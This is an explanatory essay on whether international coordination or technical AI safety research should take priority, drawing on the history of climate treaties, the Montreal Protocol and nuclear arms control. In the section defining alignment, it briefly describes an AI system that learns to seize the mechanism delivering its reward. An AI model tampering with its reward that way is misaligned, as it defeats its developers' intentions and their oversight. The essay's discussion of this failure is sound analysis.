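# Global coordination and technical AI safety: which should come first?

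## What does it mean to put coordination or technical safety first?

Global coordination and technical AI safety are two approaches to reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Global coordination seeks treaties, laws and agreements that keep the states and companies building AI from pursuing dangerous projects. Technical AI safety tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Researchers, funders and governments have limited time and money for either, and they disagree about the sequencing question, or which approach should come first.

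The question of which should come first owes much of its force to two older problems. States have done only part of what is needed to address climate change, and after decades of arms control the nuclear powers still hold thousands of warheads. Some people conclude from this history that coordination is the weak point and should be worked on first. Others conclude that nobody should count on coordination, so the effort should go into engineering.

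### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A terrible war would not be an existential catastrophe if civilization recovered from it. With AI, the usual worry is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by 29 governments, defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Not every loss of control would be existential. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs that beat every grandmaster fall far short of this because they can't also outdo the best physicists, programmers and military planners.

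Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to detect when they do not, for example by testing before release whether a model will deceive its users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda from an international meeting of scientists, counts assessing risks, specifying a system's purpose, building the system and checking that it works as specified as parts of technical AI safety.

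Alignment is the part of technical safety that tries to give a system the goals its developers intend. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a failure in which developers reward a system for earning human approval, and the system learns to take control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. Other parts of technical safety, such as limits on what a system can access, might still protect people after such a failure. Some authors use "alignment" more broadly to mean agreement with the values of users or society. Großmann (2026) objects in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that no stable and identifiable set of human values exists for a system to match. The narrower definition partly avoids this problem, though developers' intentions can also be unclear.

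Coordination means that states, companies or other actors keep to a shared plan that some of them would abandon if they acted alone. For example, two companies coordinate if both delay a risky model that each would release if it expected the other to release one. Agreeing on a goal does not guarantee coordination. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes collective action problems in which a safety measure fails even though everyone involved favours it, partly because each actor can benefit from the protection while leaving others to provide it.

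The boundary between the two approaches is blurred. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the joint development of safety techniques among the things on which states could cooperate, and that would be coordination and technical work in one project. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply, also needs engineers. (Safety engineers use the same word for checking that a system meets its specification, which is a different task.)

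One quantity that connects the two approaches is the safety tax, which is the time, money or performance that developers give up by building a system safely rather than as fast as possible. In *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger gave the example of keeping a human in the loop to approve what a system does, which he expected to become very expensive. The tax differs greatly between methods. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures it by how complicated a method is to implement and how much it degrades a model's general capabilities. The paper's own method adds synthetic data to the training material, and it reports only a marginal loss of capability. According to the paper, developers are also likely to adopt methods with a low tax more readily than those with a high one.

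Lead time is how long a developer can delay for safety before a less careful rival catches up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, attaches figures to it: about ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own head start. A safety method that takes two years would be affordable in the first of these worlds, perhaps in the second, and out of reach for the company on its own. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls it "burning a lead" when a developer spends its head start on safety in this way. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI company, and writes in a personal capacity.)

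A halt, an agreed and enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, would lengthen lead time for everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a halt that would last until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, possibly after decades of research. The paper distinguishes the halt from an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let states halt development on demand. A government could support building the off switch before deciding whether to use it.

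An earlier essay in Carlsmith's series combines these pieces in a simple model. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Technical work extends the range and makes a given level of capability easier to reach safely. Restraint, whether unilateral or by agreement, holds the frontier back. Both help keep the frontier inside the range, so a developer with less of one needs more of the other. With many developers, the condition has to hold for each of them, so one company's caution is not enough to make the world safe.

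### The argument from limited coordination

The case for starting with coordination, in its barest form, runs like this:

1. Humanity has coordinated poorly on climate change and nuclear weapons.
2. AI needs coordination at least as good as those problems needed.
3. Technical safety work pays off only if developers adopt its results widely.
4. So coordination should come first.

Dasdan (2025) holds a much stronger version of premise 2. *The Tragedy of Productivity* constructs a "Tragedy Index" of how hard a problem is to coordinate on, and places the governance of transformative AI orders of magnitude above both climate change and nuclear weapons. It is a preliminary working paper whose sole author devised the index, so the figure is better read as one person's structured judgment than as a measurement. Premise 3 has support from technical researchers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes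 a family of engineering strategies but acknowledges that technical solutions are not sufficient without global implementation.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They show at most that coordination is scarce and that technical work depends on it. A farmer's crop depends on rain, but the farmer does better to spend the day ploughing, because no amount of work will make it rain. The argument also needs the premise that extra effort can improve coordination enough to matter, and that the same effort would achieve less elsewhere.

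People who deny that premise can build the mirror image of the argument:

1. Humanity has coordinated poorly on climate change and nuclear weapons.
2. So coordination good enough for AI will probably not arrive in time, whatever extra effort goes into it.
3. Some technical safety work pays off without it.
4. So that technical work should come first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, reasoned in a similar way from the cost of mass politics. He contrasted majoritarian strategies, which need a political movement to win over much of society, with local ones, which need only a concentrated group and its funding. The majoritarian kind takes enormous effort and some luck, he wrote, and local strategies are ordinarily the more plausible. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, with which he has long worked, now favours a global pause.)

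Step 3 of the mirror argument contradicts premise 3 of the original, and it could be true in two ways. A developer with enough lead time might use a safety method alone, build a powerful system safely, and use that system to protect everyone else. Or a method's safety tax might be so low that every developer would adopt it and keep using it out of self-interest, without any coordination. So the two arguments disagree about whether effort can increase coordination, and about whether safety methods can succeed without it. The history of climate and nuclear policy bears on the first disagreement but offers little evidence on the second, which depends on how large the safety tax is.

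### Three senses of "first"

"First" can mean earlier in time. A government that put coordination first in this sense would agree to a halt now and leave most alignment research for the years of the halt. A company that put technical safety first would develop safety methods now and expect treaties later, perhaps once there was a proven standard for them to require.

Putting one field first can also mean giving it priority for the next researcher or the next dollar, which is compatible with working on both fields at the same time. Suppose a hundred people work on alignment and five work on verifying treaties. Someone could believe that alignment deserves most of the total and still send the next recruit to verification, because a sixth person there would add more than a hundred-and-first in alignment. The same person might reverse this advice a few years later, after verification had grown.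 Much of the disagreement among funders is about where the next person or dollar should go, and ranking the two fields by overall importance does not settle it.

Coordination or technical safety has logical priority if the other cannot work without it. *Against racing to AGI* comes close to claiming this for coordination when it says that, without it, humanity is unlikely to reduce catastrophic risk substantially. But coordination can also depend on technical work. States can hardly rely on a halt if they cannot detect a secret training run, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists certain verification mechanisms among the research topics on which even rivals could benefit from cooperating.

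These senses of "first" are easy to confuse. Premise 3, that technical work is useful only if developers adopt its results widely, is about dependence, so it doesn't directly support a conclusion about timing or money. A vaccine prevents no disease until clinics administer it, but if the vaccine takes ten years to develop and the clinics take one year to build, the laboratory should start well before the builders. How long each kind of work takes and how many people already do it matter at least as much as which kind depends on the other.

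### Three readings of "limited capacity"

People who say that humanity has a limited capacity to coordinate may mean a fixed ceiling, a budget or a skill.

On the ceiling reading, the structure of the problem sets a limit that effort cannot raise. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, takes roughly this view of worldwide control of AI. It holds that no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries press ahead, though it still sees value in treaties against some malicious uses. Dasdan also attributes coordination failures to structure. One of the defining conditions Dasdan gives is that each actor gains by defecting whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma of game theory.

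Carlsmith doubts that AI development must have this form, and gives an example with two countries. One country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country lowers the risk by rushing too. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, and most conceivable gains from winning would not be worth that. Each side then does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint is stable once both expect it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The percentages are illustrative, and Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might rush anyway. Still, the example shows that players with a poor record could reach a better outcome, which a fixed ceiling would rule out. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, expresses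 the doubt more practically. She points out that several heads of AI companies say the danger is grave, and asks what exactly would stop them from agreeing to pause together.

On the budget reading, governments can coordinate on only a limited number of issues at once. Politics at NYU's *Denuclearization the forgotten crisis in an age of distractions* (2025), an opinion piece, complains that President Biden's meetings with Xi Jinping dealt largely with trade and AI governance rather than nuclear arms control. The piece does not show that AI displaced arms control, or that disarmament would have advanced if AI had been left off the agenda. But if diplomatic attention is this scarce, pursuing an AI treaty slows progress on reducing warheads or emissions, in addition to costing money. The same reasoning applies within AI policy. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do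 about them* advises policymakers with shrinking resources to spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI while preparing for the existential ones.

On the third reading, coordination is a skill that grows with practice. Kristian Rönn, who worked on climate before AI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we need to learn how to govern globally", and that he started with climate because global governance already had momentum there. If he is right, even a disappointing climate agreement may leave negotiators, inspectors and habits that a later agreement on AI can use, and states could coordinate better than their record suggests.

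What the first premise supports depends on how it is read. If coordination has a fixed ceiling below what AI requires, extra work on it would be wasted, which favours the mirror argument. If coordination is a skill, early effort on it looks better, provided that there is time to practise and that experience of coordinating on emissions or warheads carries over to computer chips. The budget reading favours neither side by itself, but under it anyone who proposes more diplomacy on AI has to say what governments should do less of.

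### Four positions

Four answers to the sequencing question recur in the debate.

- Coordination first: states should agree on and enforce limits on AI, up to a halt, before anyone builds much more capable systems.
- Technical work first: researchers should develop methods that make AI safe without waiting for an agreement that may never come.
- Both at once: each kind of work makes the other easier or more useful, so neither should wait.
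- Older risks first: humanity should develop no new dangerous technology until it has made the existing ones, above all nuclear weapons, safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts coordination first. It argues that alignment is likely to be hard, but calls for a halt even if alignment proves easy, because other problems would still need time. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter leans towards putting technical safety first.

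Carlsmith wants serious effort on restraint, but he rejects the advice that safety researchers should all but abandon technical work to campaign for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It treats coordination as a continuing part of safety, involved in evaluation, monitoring and incident response, and not as the last step in a sequence. On that view, asking which should come earlier in time is partly misplaced, but it is still necessary to decide where the next dollar should go.

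Phil Tanny states the fourth position most clearly, in a series of forum comments. He compares humanity to a teenager who asks for a car but should first show that he can ride a moped without crashing it. He would end all funding for AI, synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology until humanity has freed itself from the nuclear danger that began in 1945. Tanny uses "existential threat" to mean a possible collapse of civilization. Nuclear weapons meet that definition more easily than one that requires extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He is less strict about attention than about funding. He would not object if a quarter of the discussion went to particular dangers such as AI, as long as the rest went to the accelerating growth of knowledge, which he regards as their common source.

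## What has coordination on climate change achieved?

The premise that humanity has coordinated poorly on climate change is about half right. Nearly every state joined the climate treaties, and greenhouse gas emissions now grow more slowly than before, but they remain far above what the treaties' goals allow. States did much better with their treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer. Comparing the two cases helps show when an agreement works and whether the necessary technology has to exist first.

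### What the treaties asked for

In 1992 states adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. It requires members to report their emissions and take measures to limit them, but sets no binding caps. The convention came into force in 1994 and has 198 parties, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*.

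The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding caps only for industrialised countries, which agreed to bring their joint emissions about 5% below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. China and India had no caps. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998, but the Senate opposed it and his successor rejected it (Carbon Brief, *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*). Canada, whose emissions were well over its target, withdrew in 2011 without penalty. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov et al., 2016) found that all 36 full participants complied, nine of them by buying credits for reductions made elsewhere. Much of the joint reduction came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry in the early 1990s, not from the protocol.

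In the Paris Agreement of 2015, states set a common goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. They stopped negotiating one another's emissions caps. Instead, each country writes its own pledge and renews it every five years. A country that misses its pledge faces no sanction.

### What happened to emissions

Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these pledges with the cuts needed to meet the temperature goals. Its 2026 assessment puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Compounded, those rates put annual emissions more than 50% above their 1990 level. The 2025 figure is slightly lower than the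 2024 figure, but UNEP considers the estimate too uncertain to show that emissions have peaked.

Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the executive summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). On the best path still available, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. To stay on that path, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 11–15% if countries carry them out in full.

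According to UNEP projections reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Full delivery of the pledges would reduce that to 2.6°C, and meeting the net-zero targets as well would reduce it to about 2.1°C. When states adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming was 3–3.5°C according to UNEP, as cited in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, or around 4°C according to Dawn. Projected warming under current policies has therefore fallen by between 0.2°C and about 1.2°C, depending on the starting point.

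UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). This claim is hard to check, because nobody can observe the same decade without the agreement, and slower growth in China or cheaper solar panels would have lowered the projections anyway. A smaller problem with the series is that the gap between what countries pledge and what their policies would achieve appears to have narrowed in 2026, mostly because UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations after the United States left.

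### The United States and COP31

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first exit took effect in November 2020, it returned in February 2021, and its second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). It is also leaving the 1992 convention, which the Senate had ratified unanimously, but remains a party on paper until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2026). It is the first country to leave the convention, and it accounts for nearly a quarter of the carbon dioxide that countries have emitted from fossil fuels since 1850, according to figures in AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

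The Paris Agreement has survived the exit of the United States, its richest member. No other country has followed, though partly because membership requires so little. Climate Action Tracker, a research collaboration, estimates that the American exit will add 0.1°C of warming (*US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

The remaining parties, who decide by consensus, met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 for COP31, the convention's annual conference. The hosts' draft of an overall political agreement, the "Antalya pact", contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, and the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung write in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) that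 many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weaknesses, and that the EU wrecked it by threatening to walk out. Separate talks on cutting emissions also ended without a decision. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft from those talks, according to a Delhi think tank cited in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

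The conference did settle 36 other agenda items, many of them procedural. Countries evidently found it easier to agree on building more of something than on giving something up. Outside the negotiations, about 80 of them signed up to a voluntary global target of getting 35% of final energy consumption from electricity by 2035.

### Why countries cut less than they want cut

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. Economists call it free-riding when a country benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own.

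Suppose, for example, that the world has fifty identical countries, and each can make one cut in emissions for $25 billion. Every cut spares each country $2 billion of damage, or $100 billion in total. A country acting alone would pay $25 billion to avoid $2 billion of damage, so each has a strong incentive not to act, and none does. If all fifty act, each pays $25 billion and avoids $100 billion of damage, a net gain of $75 billion.

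Now suppose some of them sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. With thirteen members, each avoids $26 billion of damage for $25 billion, so the cuts are just worth making. If one member left, the other twelve would gain only $24 billion each for the same cost and would stop cutting, so the country that left would be worse off. But in a treaty with fourteen members, any one of them could leave, save $25 billion and lose only $2 billion, because the other thirteen would carry on. The treaty therefore shrinks to thirteen members. They gain $1 billion each, and the thirty-seven countries outside gain $26 billion each without making any cuts. In general, if a cut costs *c* and brings each country a benefit *b*, the stable treaty has the smallest number of members *k* for which *kb* is at least *c*.

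The dollar figures are invented, but the pattern follows the economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which showed that treaties without outside enforcement tend to achieve least where cooperation would bring the largest gains. His model leaves out a good deal, including differences in size between countries. A large country keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. The model also omits local benefits, such as cleaner air from closing a coal plant, which give a country a reason to act whatever others do.

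The model predicts small treaties, but almost every country has joined the climate treaties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. Their argument offers a way to reconcile the model with the treaties' wide membership. It also makes Kyoto's perfect compliance record look less impressive, along with the near-universal membership of an agreement in which each country sets its own pledge.

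Weak enforcement keeps the obligations shallow. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty, but it could avoid the penalty by refusing a target for that period or by leaving, as Canada did. Commitments to fund other countries are also shallow. At COP31, governments pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with warming. The fund's target is at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029.

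### Cheap solar power and batteries

In the fifty-country example, a treaty becomes unnecessary if the cost of a cut falls below $2 billion, because each country would then make the cut for its own benefit. Something like this has happened to part of the energy system. The International Renewable Energy Agency, in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2023* (2024), found that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.4 cents in 2023. BloombergNEF's annual survey found that lithium-ion battery packs, which store that electricity and power vehicles, cost an average of $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, more than 90% less than in 2010.

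Solar cells and lithium-ion batteries were first developed for reasons other than climate policy. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and early cells powered satellites. Sony first sold lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for consumer electronics. Both technologies worked long before they were cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels.

Governments did much to close the gap for solar. Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) describes how American public research developed the technology, Japan and then Germany created markets for it, and Chinese manufacturers scaled up production. A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years, and German electricity customers paid the difference. As production grew, the price of panels fell by roughly 20% each time the total ever produced doubled. At that rate,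 ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would reduce the price to about 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰).

A correlation between solar panel output and price doesn't prove that higher output lowered the price, since cheaper panels also sell better. To separate the causes, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik broke the cost of a panel into parts such as silicon use, efficiency and factory size in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), and calculated how much each contributed to the decline between 1980 and 2012. They estimated that policies that enlarged the market account for about 60% of the decline, through private research and larger factories. Climate policy probably mattered less for batteries at first, because phones and laptops provided the early market, and more later, when governments subsidised electric cars.

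The treaties' role in this is harder to establish. Germany already had a weaker law of the same kind in 1991, before the convention came into force. China's support for its manufacturers was industrial policy as much as climate policy. Kyoto's targets gave European governments a reason to pay for expensive panels, but a few determined countries might have done so anyway.

There is better evidence that cheap technology made climate targets easier to accept. At COP28 in 2023, states agreed to work towards tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030, which would have looked ruinously expensive at 2010 prices. Clean capacity has grown three times faster since 2015 than forecasters expected, according to UNEP findings reported in GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026).

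Still, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose again in 2025. Cheap solar power can meet new demand without closing an existing coal plant, and it does little to cut emissions from cement or cattle. Government policy can also raise emissions. American emissions rose by about 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to VOV's *Mỹ rút khỏi Thỏa thuận Paris*, which links the trend to growing electricity demand and to federal policies such as keeping coal plants open and ending tax credits for wind and solar. Mohamed Adow, director of the think tank Power Shift Africa, complained in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* that political leaders were moving too slowly while the technology advanced quickly.

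### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would break the layer down. In March 1985 states adopted a framework convention that set no binding cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. States agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after the chemists' warning.

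The Montreal Protocol at first required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Negotiators tightened it in 1990 to a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. Every UN member state has since joined, and states have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues (2007) estimated in *The Importance of the Montreal Protocol in Protecting Climate* that the protocol's effect on warming by 2010 would be five to six times the Kyoto Protocol's first-period target.

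Barrett compared the two protocols in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) and attributed much of the difference to enforcement through trade. The Montreal Protocol bars members from trading CFCs, or certain products containing them, with non-members. In the fifty-country example, a country that leaves a treaty of all fifty saves $25 billion and loses $2 billion, so a loss of trade worth more than $23 billion would keep it in. The threat works only once enough countries have joined for exclusion to hurt, so the protocol came into force only after at least eleven countries that together used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their added costs. The threat and the payments together left states little reason to stay out, and members rarely had to restrict trade with non-members.

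Montreal also dealt with an easier problem. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an American government estimate that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, mostly from fewer deaths by skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The United States therefore didn't need to wait for others to act. He also cites estimates that Kyoto would cost the country far more than it would gain, although these use lower figures for climate damage than many economists would use now. A couple of dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, while the whole economy depends on fossil fuels. Because of these differences, copying Montreal's sanctions would not have been enough to rescue Kyoto. A carbon tariff has to cover far more trade, and it provokes resentment. At COP31, developing countries were still protesting against the EU's charge on carbon-intensive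 imports.

Some substitutes for CFCs were available before the treaty, and others came after it. Spray cans could already use other propellants, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. For refrigeration and electronics, chemists knew of candidates, but nobody was making them at scale. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) describes how DuPont, the largest producer, searched for substitutes in the late 1970s but cut the work back around 1981, when regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986, with a treaty in prospect, and commercial production of the main new refrigerant began only after 1987. Eugénie Dugoua found in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes increased sharply after the agreement, compared with those on similar chemicals that it didn't cover.

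### Which came first?

For both ozone and climate, a workable but expensive or unfinished technology existed before any serious agreement. Governments then gave companies a reason to improve it, and the improvements let governments ask for more. That incentive came from an international treaty for CFCs and mostly from national subsidies for solar power. Waiting for a finished technology would have been a mistake in both cases, because companies had little reason to finish it while nobody was required or paid to use it. An agreement made before any workable technology existed would probably have fared badly too. Negotiators in Montreal could ask for a 50% cut partly because some uses of CFCs, such as spray cans, had already proved easy to give up.

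The solar case also shows how action by a few countries, with or without an agreement, can do more good than their number suggests. Other countries could free-ride on Germany's emissions cuts, but by paying for solar panels Germany also helped to lower the price for everyone, so countries that had promised nothing began to buy them out of self-interest. Montreal's negotiators started with a cut too small to save the ozone layer, but they wrote in regular reviews of the science and the available substitutes, which gave them an occasion to tighten the limits as the cost of compliance fell. The Paris Agreement has a similar cycle, with new pledges every five years, but it has no trade penalty to enforce them, and its members have yet to make the cuts that their own temperature goal requires.

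## What has nuclear disarmament achieved?

Nuclear disarmament has gone further than the effort to cut greenhouse gases. The world has about 83% fewer nuclear warheads than in 1986, while annual emissions are still well above their 1990 level. But nine states together still hold more than 12,000 warheads, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals.

Whether this record counts as a success depends on the goal. People who want to control nuclear weapons may hope to abolish them, stop more states from getting them, prevent their use in war or prevent accidents. Progress towards one goal can set back another. Keeping armed bombers in the air, for example, may deter an attack, but it makes a crash with a bomb on board more likely.

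### The Baruch Plan

The first official attempt at abolition came in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs in stages. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it.

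Within days, the Soviet Union proposed a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the Security Council veto would stay. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Any staged plan favours one side at each stage. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet nuclear resources, so the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn, having given up little. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have exposed secrets that the Soviet Union considered vital to its security.

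Many American officials saw little need for a deal because they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000 warheads.

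The plan also had a technical weakness. Baruch had adapted it from a report by a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group proposed supplying power plants with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Experts then believed such fuel was possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that it isn't. If the Soviet Union had accepted the plan, the new authority would have had to find another safeguard.

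### Limits and reductions

The two superpowers later settled for limiting their long-range weapons. Their main agreements were:

| Agreement | Signed | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years | Expired in 1977, though both sides continued to observe it |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Never came into force |
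| INF | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile. The world total of nuclear warheads kept rising until 1986, when it reached about 70,300 by the estimate of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. The INF treaty was the first to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991.

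Treaties account for only part of the fall since then. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The Cold War was ending and neither side wanted so many. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspect that states often promise in treaties what they would have done anyway, and this fits some of the cuts. It fits the last years of New START less well. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but pledged to respect the treaty's caps, and both sides appear to have stayed close to them.

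*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States held almost 86% of them. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, although part of that increase comes from a revised estimate of Russia's arsenal. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled each year.

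Abolition is a long way off. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### After New START

New START gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. As the treaty's end approached, President Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), President Trump did not take up the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part.

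The treaty expired on 5 February. A day later the Kremlin said that both governments saw the need to start talks as soon as possible (the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)). Six months later the two countries had neither limits nor talks, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

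On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no time frame and made no commitment to cut their arsenals, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The sentence about nuclear war dates from the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev summit. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* points out that the 1985 summit helped prepare the way for the INF treaty two years later. This time the governments are further apart on who should act first. China insists that the United States and Russia make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits (Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). It has about 620 warheads, while they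 have more than 5,000 each.

Public figures don't yet show whether the treaty's expiry has set off a new build-up, because SIPRI's January counts came just before it. Later counts will be less certain without the treaty's declarations, which were an official source of data on American and Russian deployments.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The five that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and gained access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Almost every state has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North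 Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on their territory.

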